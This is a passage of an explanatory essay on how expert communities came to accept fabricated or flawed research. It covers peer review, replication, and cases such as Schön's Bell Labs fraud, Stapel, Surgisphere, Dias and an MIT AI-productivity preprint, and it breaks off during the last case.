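# Historical cases of expert communities accepting persuasive but false work

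## How experts come to accept a result

Researchers in every field rely on results that they have not checked themselves, and some of those results are false. Specialists have published, cited and taught false work, and have given prizes for it. Some authors invented their data, some wrote nonsense on purpose, some reported only the analysis that came out well, and others simply made a mistake. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, fabricated measurements that leading journals published, and in 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article of deliberate nonsense in a journal of cultural studies. Mathematicians have relied for years on proofs that had gaps. How such work came to be accepted is a historical question, but it also matters in practice now that AI systems can write papers and proofs in bulk. This section starts with how papers are ordinarily accepted, because false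 papers mostly enter the literature the same way sound ones do.

### From submission to use

The first people to check a result are those who produced it. Co-authors read drafts and argue about the conclusions, but they usually trust one another on the parts of the work they did not see. *Improving reproducibility of data analysis and code in medical research*, a set of recommendations from 2025, notes that colleagues at medical institutions seldom examine one another's code, although code review is widespread in software engineering.

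The authors can then post the paper publicly as a preprint, before any journal's reviewers have read it, or submit it to a journal, and many do both. At the journal, an editor judges whether the paper is worth reviewers' time and, if so, sends it to a few other specialists for peer review. The reviewers return comments for the authors, private comments for the editor, and a recommendation to accept, revise or reject (Schulte, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024, *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts*). The editor weighs these and decides. Reviewers check the methods and reasoning as the authors describe them, but they take it on trust that the description is accurate.

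Routine peer review is newer than its prestige suggests. Horbach and Halffman (2018), in *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, date the regular use of outside reviewers to the years after the Second World War, and *Nature* adopted it only in 1973. They find that people now expect peer review to do four things: assure quality and accuracy, rank published work, treat authors fairly, and keep fraud out. The expectation that it will keep fraud out is the newest and most disputed. It became prominent in the late 1980s, when American scientists facing scandals and the threat of congressional intervention pointed to peer review as a safeguard. Many editors and publishers objected then, and still do, that peer review was not designed to stop fraud.

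After a paper is published, anyone can object to it by writing to the journal, commenting on sites such as PubPeer or publishing a contrary result. The journal can then correct the paper or retract (formally withdraw) it, but nobody has the job of rechecking every paper. Horbach and Halffman describe two views of the literature. In the older view, it is a library, where a doubtful paper stays on the shelf and later papers answer it. In the newer view, it is a database of facts from which editors ought to delete false entries, and readers who assume this has been done will trust the literature too much.

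Scientists check a paper least when they cite it, since they can do so after reading only its summary. Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2025), in *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, asked 452 professors in the United States and India which signals make a published finding credible. The professors most often named the study's design and its theoretical basis. Engineers also looked for shared data and code, social scientists for the sample size, and some respondents, particularly the Americans, for the reputation of the author and the journal. Some later readers therefore treat a journal's name as evidence, although the journal's reviewers had relied on the authors' word.

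Using a result is the strongest check on it. In a survey of American and Indian professors, about 60% of the Americans and 53% of the Indians had tried to repeat another researcher's work. Of those who had tried, only 34% of the Americans and 15% of the Indians reported that the result held up. These figures need careful interpretation because only about one in twenty of the people invited answered the survey, and some attempts failed because the researchers lacked money or time or the paper left out details. Failed attempts often stay private, so the next laboratory may try the same thing without knowing that it failed before.

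### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer normally receives the text, figures, tables, and any supplementary files, and can check a good deal from them. Schulte and colleagues tell reviewers to ask whether the design fits the question, whether the sample resembles the population the authors write about, how the authors handled missing data, and whether the conclusions go further than the results. *From novice to expert*, a guide for new reviewers, adds smaller checks on the figures, such as whether the scale exaggerates an effect and whether the spread of the raw data appears beside the averages.

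The reviewer does not see the laboratory, the instruments or the patients, and does not receive the notebooks or the analyses that the authors ran and discarded. Accounts differ on whether reviewers see raw data and code. *How does peer review support integrity in research?*, from the publisher Taylor & Francis, tells authors that reviewers will often ask for the raw data, though a publisher has reasons to describe the process at its best. Schulte and colleagues write that journals rarely require data and code, so statistical reviewers cannot vouch that the authors' software did what the methods section describes. *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* reports that most interviewees who had reviewed papers did not ask for data or code when the conference did not require it. This fits Schulte and colleagues' account better, but the interviews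 cover only one small field.

Even when authors submit their code, reviewers may not run it. One engineer in India told Chakravorti and colleagues of being unwilling to do so as a reviewer because of time pressure.

Later readers often cannot check the data either. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers in the SCORE project, a large check of social and behavioural research. *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* reports that 22 of 118 medical review authors sent some or all of their data and code when asked. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* describes numerous ecology papers whose authors said they had shared data or code, but the files were missing or the links were broken. A few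 journals now employ data editors who check the files independently.

Custom matters as much as access in peer review. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says in its *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017) that peer review depends largely on trust. It advises reviewers who suspect misconduct to tell the editor and not investigate alone. The historian Melinda Baldwin, interviewed in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022), said that most referees start by assuming the authors are truthful, so they don't search the data for signs of fabrication. Making an accusation is also risky, especially for a junior reviewer, because the editor knows who wrote the report.

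Baldwin could not think of a documented case in which peer review had uncovered fraud, though she thought it likely that some existed. Several editors and research-integrity staff commented under the interview that they had seen it happen. Both can be right, because a fraud that a reviewer stops stays in the editor's confidential files, while one that gets into print may become a public scandal. The famous cases are therefore failures of review, and nobody can work out from them how often review succeeds. In a survey that LSE (2017) reported, researchers in science, technology and medicine gave peer review an average of 6 for detecting fraud, against 7.7 for what it should achieve in an ideal world. This was the survey's widest gap between actual and ideal ratings.

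### Four sources of false work

In rules published in the Federal Register (2024), the US Department of Health and Human Services defines *fabrication* as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them." It treats *falsification* separately, as manipulating materials or equipment, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Many cases involve both. To find misconduct, investigators must show that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so honest error does not count.

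A *hoax paper* is also deceptive, but its authors intend to be found out. They submit work they know is unsound to see whether a journal will accept it, and then usually announce what they did.

In *selective analysis*, often called p-hacking, the data are real. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A single test of an effect that does not exist therefore has about a 5% chance of giving a false positive. If a team runs ten independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team then reports only a significant result, readers will think the risk was 5%. Collecting data until the result becomes significant also raises the risk of a false positive. People can do this without feeling that they are cheating, and the line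 between selective analysis and falsification is unclear. Under the US rules, omitting results can be misconduct, but only if it departs significantly from the accepted practices of the field, and in some fields selective reporting has been common.

*Honest error* ranges from a mislabelled sample to a gap in a proof. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, which he called N-rays. Other laboratories could not find it. According to Baldwin, the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and removed a supposedly essential crystal from the apparatus, and Blondlot reported no change in what he saw. He seems to have believed in his rays throughout.

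Telling fraud from honest error requires establishing what the author knew, which can be very hard. A dispute that began in the 1980s over the biologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari's data involved Congress and the Secret Service before she was exonerated.

### Visible and hidden flaws

Whether a reader could have noticed a flaw is a separate question from whether the author knew about it. Suppose a hypothetical paper on a drug trial reports that 20 patients took the drug, none dropped out, and 37% recovered. The percentage is impossible, since seven patients out of 20 would be 35% and eight would be 40%. This is a *visible flaw* because a competent reader could find it using only the text and simple arithmetic.

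In another hypothetical trial, 12 of 20 patients reportedly recovered on the drug and 4 of 20 on a placebo. The arithmetic is right, the statistical test is suitable and the conclusion is modest, but the doctor who ran the trial made up five of the twelve recoveries. This is a *hidden flaw*, which even a careful reader can't find in the paper because the evidence is in the patients' records.

A reviewer who misses an impossible percentage has done the job badly, but even a good reviewer may accept a paper with invented patients, because more careful reading would not reveal the invention. Hoaxers usually choose visible flaws because they want to show that a reviewer should have caught them. Fabrication is mostly hidden, though fabricators sometimes make visible mistakes, such as using one image for two experiments. Selective analysis is also hidden unless the authors registered their plan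 beforehand and a reviewer compares it with the paper. An error in a complete mathematical proof is visible in principle because the whole argument is on the page, but a specialist may need months to find it.

When a journal requires raw data, anyone who looks can see some flaws that would otherwise stay hidden. Horbach and Halffman make a related point about software that detects copied text, altered images and faulty statistics. A journal can reasonably expect its whole review process to catch problems that it could not expect a single reviewer to catch.

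### Reproduction, robustness and replication

There are three main ways to test a published result again, and they catch different faults. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) separates them by what stays the same:

- *Reproduction* uses the same data and the same analysis. In the drug trial, someone takes the original data file, repeats the calculation and sees whether the published numbers come out.
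- *Robustness* testing uses the same data with other justifiable analyses, for example one that allows for the patients' ages.
- *Replication* puts the same question to independent data, which here means treating new patients.

Reproduction exposes slips in calculation and reporting. It would not catch the doctor's invented recoveries, because they are in the data file, or a programming mistake if the second team simply reran the first team's code. Robustness tests are better at exposing selective analysis, because a result that depends on one lucky choice tends to disappear when the analysis is done in other ways. Only replication brings in new evidence about the world. But a failed replication does not prove the original false, because the new patients may differ in some way that matters, or the new study may have low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting the effect even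 if it is real. A successful replication does not prove the original honest either, since a person who makes up data can still guess the correct result.

Older titles can mislead because usage has varied. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) made the same distinction between reproducing and replicating, but noted that some fields reversed the two terms, including computer science under the 2016 definitions of its main professional society. The Center for Open Science itself once ran "reproducibility projects" that collected new data and so were replications by its current definitions.

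### How far acceptance went

"Accepted" can mean that a journal published the work, that many people cited it, that institutions honoured it with prizes or posts, or that others relied on it in their own experiments, treatments or proofs. Work can be accepted in some of these ways without the others, and the order varies. Mathematicians can rely on a lemma in their proofs for decades without it winning anyone a prize, and many hoax papers gained no acceptance beyond publication because their authors soon confessed.

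Publication, citation and reliance reveal different things about a community of experts. Publication shows that an editor, and usually a few reviewers, accepted the work. Heavy citation involves far more people, but some cite a paper in passing and others cite it to disagree. Reliance reveals the most, because people who spend months on work that depends on a result have a strong reason to find out whether it is true. Many false results are found to be false at this stage.

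The evidence comes in six main kinds. Replication projects and experiments on reviewers can yield rates, because researchers choose a set of papers or reviewers and count the outcomes. Investigations and failed proofs are known only because somebody found the fault, so they are better for showing how a deception or mistake worked than how common it is.

| Kind of evidence | Main question it can answer |
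|---|---|
| Official investigations of fraud | How did the author deceive specialists, and which records exposed it? |
| Hoax papers | Will particular journals accept work with visible flaws? |
| Large replication projects | What share of a field's published findings holds up on new data? |
| Accepted proofs that failed | How long can an error last when the whole argument is open to readers? |
| Experiments on reviewers | How many known errors do reviewers find? |
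| Records of citation and retraction | How far does false work spread, and do corrections reach the people who use it? |

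## The Schön fraud at Bell Labs

Jan Hendrik Schön worked at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey from 1998 until September 2002, when the laboratory fired him for scientific misconduct. By then he had published some of the most admired physics papers of the time, and many of them contained fabricated data. Bell Labs had asked a committee led by an outside physicist to investigate, and made the committee's report public. *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon* (Goodstein, 2002) called this a rare instance of openness. The report and later interviews show in unusual detail how a fabricator persuaded specialists and what eventually exposed him.

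### What Schön claimed

Schön arrived as a junior researcher under Bertram Batlogg, a leading authority on superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. Christian Kloc, a chemist at the laboratory, was growing exceptionally pure crystals of organic (carbon-based) molecules. Organic materials include plastics, so people hoped to make flexible electronics from them, but charge moves poorly through most of them. Schön's job was to turn Kloc's crystals into devices and measure them.

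Most of Schön's famous results depended on the field-effect transistor. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) explained the version he described. A thin insulating layer covers the crystal, and a metal electrode, the gate, sits on top. A voltage on the gate draws charge to the crystal's surface, which lets current flow along it between two other electrodes. With enough charge, a normally insulating material might become a metal or even a superconductor without any added chemicals.

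Every insulator fails if the field across it is too strong. Natelson (2018), in *Looking back on the Schön affair*, calculates the resulting limit on the number of electrons per unit area for silicon dioxide, a very good insulator. The limit is *n* = κε₀*E*/*e*, where κ is the insulator's dielectric constant (3.9 for silicon dioxide), ε₀ is a constant of nature, *E* is the strongest field the insulator can stand (about 10⁹ volts per metre) and *e* is the charge of one electron. This gives about 2 × 10¹³ electrons per square centimetre. Schön reported more than ten times as many. He said he did it with aluminium oxide films he had made on a coating machine in his old laboratory at the University of Konstanz in Germany. No other group could reach such charge densities, so none could quickly confirm or refute his results.

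With these films, Schön seemed able to produce one celebrated effect after another. According to Natelson's chronology, he reported in April 2000 that crystals of C60, a ball-shaped carbon molecule, became superconducting under the gate. In June he reported the quantum Hall effect, a fragile effect that physicists look for in extremely clean crystals, and in July a laser made from an organic material. In March 2001 he claimed superconductivity in polythiophene, a plastic that other laboratories could buy. That autumn he and the chemist Zhenan Bao described a transistor with a working layer one molecule thick, and then a version in which single molecules seemed to do the switching. If this was right, circuits could shrink to the size of molecules. Colleagues began to talk of a Nobel prize.

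Farrar (2002), in *For whom the Bell tolls?*, counted 74 papers by Schön in two and a half years, 15 of them in *Nature* and *Science*. David Kaiser, a historian of physics, noted in *American Scientist* (2009) that Schön produced seven papers in November 2001, more than most scientists submit in a year. Schön had no technician, students or postdocs, and his devices supposedly had to be sent across the Atlantic to be coated. Natelson, who had worked at Bell Labs, thinks people should have seen at the time that this rate was absurd.

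### Why physicists believed him

Schön's claims were astonishing, but they followed from established physics. Researchers had known since 1991 that C60 superconducts when metals such as potassium are added to it, ideally giving each molecule about three extra electrons. Schön claimed to have used a gate to supply the electrons instead. "It seemed so plausible," the physicist Arthur Hebard said in Salon's *Big trouble in the world of "Big Physics"*.

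Schön also fitted his results to what the people judging them expected. In her book *Plastic Fantastic* (2009), the journalist Eugenie Reich reconstructed how he did it. *The Schoen Affair*, a summary of a talk to physicists, lists her evidence as interviews with 125 scientists, emails, reviews of the papers and analyses of the fake data. In a later podcast interview with Kuper-Smith, *105. Eugenie Reich (Part 1)*, she called Schön a "mirror of the fantasies of the theoretical physicists" at Bell Labs. He would show data to one colleague, learn how the effect ought to look, refine the data and then ask someone else what the data meant. Some colleagues reasoned that he could not be faking an effect he did not understand. When people who had tried to repeat his work told him which settings had failed, he passed this on to others as advice.

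Referees helped him in the same way. According to Kaiser, they wanted to know whether Schön had checked for another effect or measured another quantity before they would believe in superconductivity. He then delivered exactly those results. Such demands normally make a paper more reliable because the author has to go back to the laboratory. Schön could invent the data instead, so his papers became more convincing but no more accurate.

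Richard Greene of the University of Maryland told Salon that people accepted Schön's work partly because Batlogg and Bell Labs stood behind it. Reich describes a "virtuoso defense", in which people who could not repeat an experiment assumed Schön had better materials, better equipment or more skill. In October 2001, Natelson told a well-regarded theorist from Bell Labs that the one-molecule-thick transistor made no physical sense, but the theorist was unconcerned. Natelson later called this reaction the "But he's a genius" phenomenon.

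Failed replications therefore did Schön little harm. According to Physics World's *Bell Labs in the spotlight*, physicists took them as evidence of how good Kloc's crystals and Schön's technique were. Weiss, in *Science News*, quoted the physicist Robert Dynes, who had thought that the group "had a secret they weren't divulging." Others blamed themselves, and Ball, in *Philip Ball asks if fraud is a result of communication breakdowns*, finds it touching and disturbing that highly skilled researchers assumed they were just incompetent. They also had good reason to be patient. Goodstein explains that results in this field depend heavily on the skill and luck of whoever prepares the sample, so a failure with one sample proves very little.

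Schön worked in laboratories at both Bell Labs and Konstanz, so when Bell Labs colleagues asked to see his equipment or samples, he could say that the equipment was in Konstanz or that the samples had broken in his luggage. Ball writes that when colleagues asked to examine devices under a microscope, Schön kept "forgetting" to bring them until they stopped asking. The machine in Konstanz was an ordinary one, though it had acquired a certain mystique in America.

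### Warnings in 2001

Bell Labs was badly placed to press Schön about his work. Shares in its parent company, Lucent, lost almost all their value between the end of 1999 and 2002, and the company laid off staff. Schön had three successive managers within a few months in 2001. He was also producing spectacular results at very low cost. Cherry Murray, who directed physical research, told *Physics Today* that management learned of some problems with his work in autumn 2001 but put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping ("Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct", 2002).

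Sloppiness can explain missing records and muddled descriptions, but it is a poor explanation for data that are too good. Kaiser says that the first serious inquiry into Schön's work began after a specialist noticed that some measurements followed a perfect bell curve, with none of the scatter that real experiments produce.

Scientists outside the laboratory also had doubts. In December 2001, Paul Solomon of IBM and several colleagues wrote to *Nature* questioning the physics in one of the papers. Farrar reports that the journal did not disagree with Solomon's points and told him that a reviewer had raised similar ones, but it declined to publish the letter, so other readers did not learn of these objections from the journal.

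Few of the doubters suspected deceit. At lunch in the Bell Labs cafeteria in January 2002, Natelson jokingly asked his former colleagues whether Schön's results were all made up. They chuckled nervously and exchanged glances.

That spring, some researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that graphs in two of Schön's papers, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, looked alike. The papers described transistors made from slightly different materials, yet the random wiggles in the two curves were the same at both ends of the voltage range. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same high-voltage stretch in a third paper, about crystals of a different substance, pentacene. He and Sohn found two more sets of matching curves, and in May they alerted the journals, Bell Labs, Batlogg and Schön. Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and he published a corrected one in *Science*.

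### Why identical noise is decisive

Two experiments can produce curves of the same general shape because the same physics is at work in both. Their noise, the small random deviations from that shape, should still differ because it varies with each measurement.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose a trace has 40 points and the noise at each point can take ten equally likely values. A second, independent trace has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the first at any given point, so the probability that it matches at all 40 is 10⁻⁴⁰. Comparing more graphs makes a coincidence more likely, but 1,000 such traces form only about 500,000 pairs, and the expected number of matching pairs is about 5 × 10⁻³⁵. Real noise is less varied than this, since small deviations are more common than large ones and a printed graph hides fine detail. But even if each point had a 1 in 2 chance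 of matching, all 40 would match only about once in a trillion comparisons.

The calculation shows that the two traces did not come from independent measurements, but it does not show why. In 2002 some physicists still hoped for an innocent explanation, such as a wrong file sent to a journal or a quirk of the apparatus. A mix-up became harder to believe as the examples accumulated, especially where only part of a curve matched or the scale had changed. Better crystals could have explained why other groups failed to replicate Schön's results, but they could not explain why the same random errors appeared in supposedly separate measurements.

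Most of these flaws were visible in the published papers, but only to someone who compared the right ones. The physicist Teun Klapwijk, who had refereed one of Schön's papers, pointed out that the journals had not necessarily sent the papers to the same referees.

### The Beasley committee's findings

Bell Labs formed its committee in late May 2002. Malcolm Beasley of Stanford chaired it, and two of its four other members came from Bell Labs or a company that Lucent had spun off. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) describes complaints about 25 papers with 20 coauthors. The committee selected 24 allegations from these to examine in detail and found that Schön had committed misconduct in 16. It found six more troubling but not compelling, and two had no clear relationship to a publication. The figure of 16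 counts allegations, some of which overlapped, although some later accounts give it as the number of fraudulent papers. The committee's standard of proof was a preponderance of the evidence, as in the federal rules for universities.

The committee could not check the experiments directly. Schön had made the devices, measured them and processed the data almost entirely alone, and no coauthor or colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. He had kept no proper laboratory records and had deleted virtually all the raw data files, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory. No working device survived, because they had been damaged in measurement or transit or he had thrown them away. The machine in Konstanz no longer made the remarkable films. But the committee obtained electronic drafts of many papers, which still contained the processed numbers behind the graphs.

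The committee sorted the allegations into three classes, the first of which was *substitution of data*. The clearest example was the polythiophene paper, where one figure showed the plastic's resistance at four levels of charge, with superconductivity appearing at the highest. The numbers behind the two highest-charge curves differed by a constant factor of 3.96 at every point except one. Natelson describes the two curves as the same line shifted vertically, which is how multiplication by a constant looks on a logarithmic scale. Schön acknowledged that the data were invalid but could not explain how they arose, and the committee called this a "clear, unambiguous case of scientific misconduct". Both curves were in the same figure, so any reader of *Nature* could have found the copy. Natelson had built a research project on this paper and was embarrassed to have missed it.

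The second class was *unrealistic precision*. Schön had circulated a preprint on his aluminium oxide films, and other groups studied it closely for the recipe. In the preprint, the electric fields at which the films failed formed an almost perfect bell curve. The committee judged that he would have needed 5,000 measurements to get one so smooth, and physicists expected a different shape. The curve also fitted badly with his superconductivity results. It centred on 23 million volts per centimetre, but those results needed films that could withstand about 80 million, so very few films could have been good enough.

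The third class was *conflict with known physics*. In a paper on C60, the resistance fell much more abruptly at the superconducting transition than anyone would expect in such a thin surface layer. This is weaker evidence than a copied curve, because a real discovery can also contradict expectations. But Schön admitted that the part of the curve above the transition came from an equation. "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," he told the committee.

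### Schön's reply

Schön admitted to many of the substitutions but not to deceiving anyone. He said that whole figures could have been misplaced by honest mistake, and that he had altered individual curves to show more convincingly something he had really observed. The committee answered that such frequent mistakes suggested a deeper problem, and that at a minimum he had shown "reckless disregard for the sanctity of data". In a written statement he regretted "various mistakes" and said he had never wanted to mislead anybody. Semiconductor Digest's *Bell physicist found responsible* quotes his offer to work on repeating the results, "since reproduction will be the only proof of these scientific effects." Garisto's *September 2002* (2022) reports Beasley's recollection that Schön was unflinching to the end and said he had made the changes to make the data more beautiful.

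Whether he believed this is still disputed. Goodstein argues that scientists who fake data generally think they know the right answer and want to skip the work of demonstrating it, and he thinks Schön fits the pattern. Reich is sure that Schön knew he had not seen the effects. She argues that an honest scientist who has observed something remarkable will show others the evidence that was persuasive, whereas Schön hid his data and lied about the circumstances of his experiments. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because Schön could have expected the effects to be real while knowing that he had never measured them.

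The faking may have begun before Bell Labs. Don Monroe, a committee member, recalls in *June 26, 2002* (2012) that a few days after the committee stopped accepting allegations, it received one more, about Schön's doctoral work at Konstanz. Curves for three different materials appeared to match. The committee never examined them in detail, and Konstanz's inquiry found inconsistencies but no proof of deliberate manipulation. The university revoked his doctorate in 2004, calling him "unworthy" of it. A court ruled against the revocation in 2010, but the university won in 2011.

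### The coauthors' responsibility

The committee cleared all of Schön's coauthors of misconduct. It had much more trouble judging whether they had done enough to make sure the papers were sound, because physics had no accepted standard for this. It concluded that they had mostly met their responsibilities, but it left one case unresolved. According to Physics Today, the committee concentrated on Batlogg. He had acted properly once people brought him explicit concerns, but the committee wondered whether he should have insisted on exceptional checks for such extraordinary results.

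The German research agency already had a policy that authors are "always jointly responsible" for a paper's content. Brinkman, who quotes the policy in writing for the American Physical Society, agrees with the committee that it is unworkable, since in many fields some authors contribute only one specific thing, such as a crystal. He proposes that every paper should have a senior author who must take responsibility. Brinkman was not neutral, as he had been the vice-president in charge of physical research at Bell Labs.

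The strict rule is hard to apply to Kloc, who sent crystals to groups around the world and could not watch each one make its measurements. Batlogg, by contrast, presented the results at major conferences, and people believed them partly because of his reputation. Reich found a recording in which Batlogg said "I" when answering a question about an experiment that Schön had done.

When the scandal broke, Batlogg compared himself to a passenger in a car that runs a red light. Sohn replied that Batlogg was the licensed driver and Schön the learner. Natelson said that if one of his students had brought him such results, he would have been in the laboratory turning the knobs himself, and later added that he would have done so out of excitement, not distrust. Batlogg later accepted that a coauthor must ensure the data are valid. He said he had asked Schön for more data and experimental details,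 but that in hindsight this was not enough. The American Physical Society later issued guidelines on coauthors' responsibilities, though Natelson doubts they would have changed much in this case.

### The journals' response

Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, offered the common defence that peer review does not protect against clever fraud. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, said that evaluating a paper becomes nearly impossible once referees allow for the possibility of fraud. Philip Anderson and Robert Laughlin, two Nobel laureates who had worked at Bell Labs, partly blamed the competition between *Nature* and *Science* for exciting papers.

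Reich's research gives the critics some support. She obtained correspondence about 17 of Schön's submissions and found that editors often sent them through fewer rounds of review than usual. His papers in *Science* reached print more than 25% faster than the journal's average, and its editors accepted at least one paper on a single referee's report, against their written policy. Karl Ziemelis, an editor at *Nature*, insisted that his journal had reviewed Schön's papers as rigorously as any others and that no referee had reported a problem serious enough to prevent publication. But Klapwijk said he had objected to a paper and that the journal had published it anyway. Ball's account of the reviews suggests how both could be sincere. Some referees opened with a glowing recommendation and mentioned serious problems only casually afterwards, so the editors did not realize how serious the problems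 were.

Bell Labs wrote to the eight journals affected but left it to the coauthors to retract the papers. *Science* required every author of a paper to agree to its retraction, according to an editorial in the journal. *Nature* attached notices to the online versions while it waited for the retractions. The journals eventually retracted essentially all of the major papers, including eight in *Science*. Bell Labs withdrew six US patent applications and began requiring its researchers to archive their electronic records and to post manuscripts internally for comment.

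### How much replication contributed

Failed attempts to reproduce the results made people uneasy and probably made them readier to look hard at the graphs, but in two years they did not lead to a formal accusation of fraud. MRS Bulletin (2002), a materials-science journal, was therefore only partly right to credit attempts at reproduction with identifying the flawed work. Brinkman writes that most specialists thought the authors might be wrong but did not consider fraud until people outside the subject showed them the duplicates. Reich believes that nobody would have identified Schön as a fraud if he had invented fresh noise each time. Physicists might still have abandoned his claims as unrepeatable, as they have abandoned many honest mistakes, but they would have had much less reason to distrust everything else he had published.

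Persistent questions did help to catch Schön, though less directly. One referee for *Nature* asked for data on more organic molecules, and the data Schön added included a duplicated curve. The referee was satisfied and the journal published the paper, but now other readers could find the duplicate. Reich concludes that the more details a fabricator has to supply, the harder it becomes to avoid a mistake.

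Salon reported estimates that by then about 100 groups were working on Schön's results and physicists had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to reproduce the main ones. Reich found dozens of people whose lives these attempts had derailed, and Ball notes that students and postdocs tended to suffer most.

Other researchers later achieved some of what Schön had claimed. Some groups made organic crystals in which charge moves freely, and physicists using ionic liquids as gates have reached charge densities like the ones he made up. They have also used this method to produce superconductivity in some other materials. According to Natelson, nobody has found superconductivity or the quantum Hall effect in the organic crystals that made Schön famous.

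## Other fabricated results that convinced specialists

Schön's colleagues admired measurements that only he had made. Similar cases have occurred in social psychology, medicine and economics, and again in physics. One researcher or one small company supplied the data, and highly respected people vouched for the results without seeing where the data came from. Exposure took 13 days in one case and 24 years in another. Few of these cases ended with a public finding as clear as the Beasley committee's, and some of the people involved deny wrongdoing or say they cannot explain what happened.

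### Stapel's questionnaires

Diederik Stapel was a dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and one of Europe's best-known social psychologists. His experiments seemed to show how surroundings change people's behaviour without their noticing. In a 2011 paper in *Science*, he and a coauthor reported that travellers sat further from a black person when a railway station was littered than when it was clean. An American society of experimental social psychologists had given him a career award in 2009.

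Stapel planned each study with colleagues and students in the normal way, including the wording of the questionnaires. He then told them that assistants would run it at schools where he had contacts, and some weeks later he returned with a data file he had made up. Doctoral students felt lucky to be spared the work. Hardly anyone met the assistants, visited the schools or saw a completed questionnaire.

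Three young researchers at Tilburg collected evidence against Diederik Stapel and reported him in August 2011, and he soon confessed. The three universities where he had worked each set up a committee, led by Willem Levelt, Ed Noort and Pieter Drenth. Their joint report, *Flawed Science* (2012), established fraud in 55 publications over at least seven years and identified ten doctoral dissertations that relied on his data. The committees' statisticians found effects far larger than is usual in psychology and scores that recurred from one experiment to another. Some oddities were visible in the published tables, and the committees said reviewers and coauthors had missed them because the field was generally careless about method. Leading European social psychologists objected that one man's fraud was not grounds for judging the whole discipline.

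### Surgisphere's hospital records

In May 2020, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* each published a Covid-19 paper based on a database from Surgisphere, a small American company. The surgeon Sapan Desai ran the company and coauthored both papers. The *Lancet* paper reported that, among 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, those who received the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die. Its lead author, Mandeep Mehra, was a prominent Harvard cardiologist. Within days, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial.

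Other researchers wondered how such a small company had obtained detailed records from hundreds of hospitals in a few months. More than 100 signed an open letter pointing out that the patient data from different continents looked strangely similar, and that the paper reported more hospital deaths in Australia than the whole country had recorded. Surgisphere replied that it had assigned one hospital to the wrong continent. Mehra and two other coauthors then asked for an independent audit, but Surgisphere would not release the full data, citing agreements with its clients. Both journals retracted the papers on 4 June, 13 days after the *Lancet* paper came out.

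The other *Lancet* authors had not seen the raw records before publication. In the retraction notices, they said only that they could not vouch for the data, and Desai continued to defend the database. The next day, researchers running a large British randomized trial reported that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients. Their trial, not the Surgisphere data, gave doctors good reason to stop using the drug. The case moved quickly partly because doctors needed the answer at once, and partly because anyone could compare the paper with official death counts, while there were no public records for checking Stapel's questionnaires.

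### Room-temperature superconductors

Even after the Schön case, Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester persuaded *Nature* twice. In 2020, he and his coauthors reported that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen became a superconductor at about 15 °C, but only under more than two million atmospheres of pressure. In March 2023, less than six months after retracting that paper, *Nature* published another in which they claimed superconductivity in a compound of lutetium at about 21 °C and roughly 10,000 atmospheres.

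The samples were specks squeezed between diamonds, and few laboratories could attempt the experiments, so critics asked for the raw data. It took them about a year to get it. *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper over its authors' objections because they had processed the magnetic measurements in a way the paper did not describe. The physicist James Hamlin then found a duplicate like those that had exposed Schön. An electrical curve in another paper by Dias matched a curve for a different material in Dias's doctoral thesis.

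Rochester held three inquiries that found no misconduct. A panel of outside physicists, with better access to the original data, then examined 16 allegations. It concluded in February 2024 that Dias had more likely than not committed misconduct in every one. By then *Nature* had retracted the lutetium paper at the request of eight of its eleven authors. Dias denies misconduct.

### An AI study at MIT

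University economists had largely escaped scandals of this kind until 2025. Aidan Toner-Rodgers began a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023. Near the end of his first semester, he told friends that an old classmate at a large materials-science company knew of a big experiment with AI there. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart's investigation for *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Toner-Rodgers then took the idea to David Autor, a leading labour economist. In June 2024 he presented first results to about two dozen students and professors, including Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize later that year.

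The company, which Toner-Rodgers did not name, had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool that suggested recipes for materials with the properties they specified. His November 2024 preprint reported that the tool led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes, with the largest gains among the scientists who were already the most successful. It also reported a survey in which the scientists were dissatisfied with the tool despite these gains.

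The results interested Autor and Acemoglu because they partly contradicted both men's views. Autor hoped that AI would reduce inequality by letting more people do expert work, and Acemoglu doubted that it would make workers much more productive. A finding that only partly fits experts' expectations can seem more credible than one that confirms a theory. Acemoglu called the work "fantastic" and Autor said he was "floored". An audience at the National Bureau of Economic Research received it well, a witness cited it in testimony to Congress, and *Nature* reported on it.

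The paper was a preprint that had not passed peer review or been accepted by any journal when economists, journalists and officials began using it. Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and his website said that the journal had invited him to revise and resubmit it. If so, the reviewers had not rejected it, but his website is weak evidence of that.

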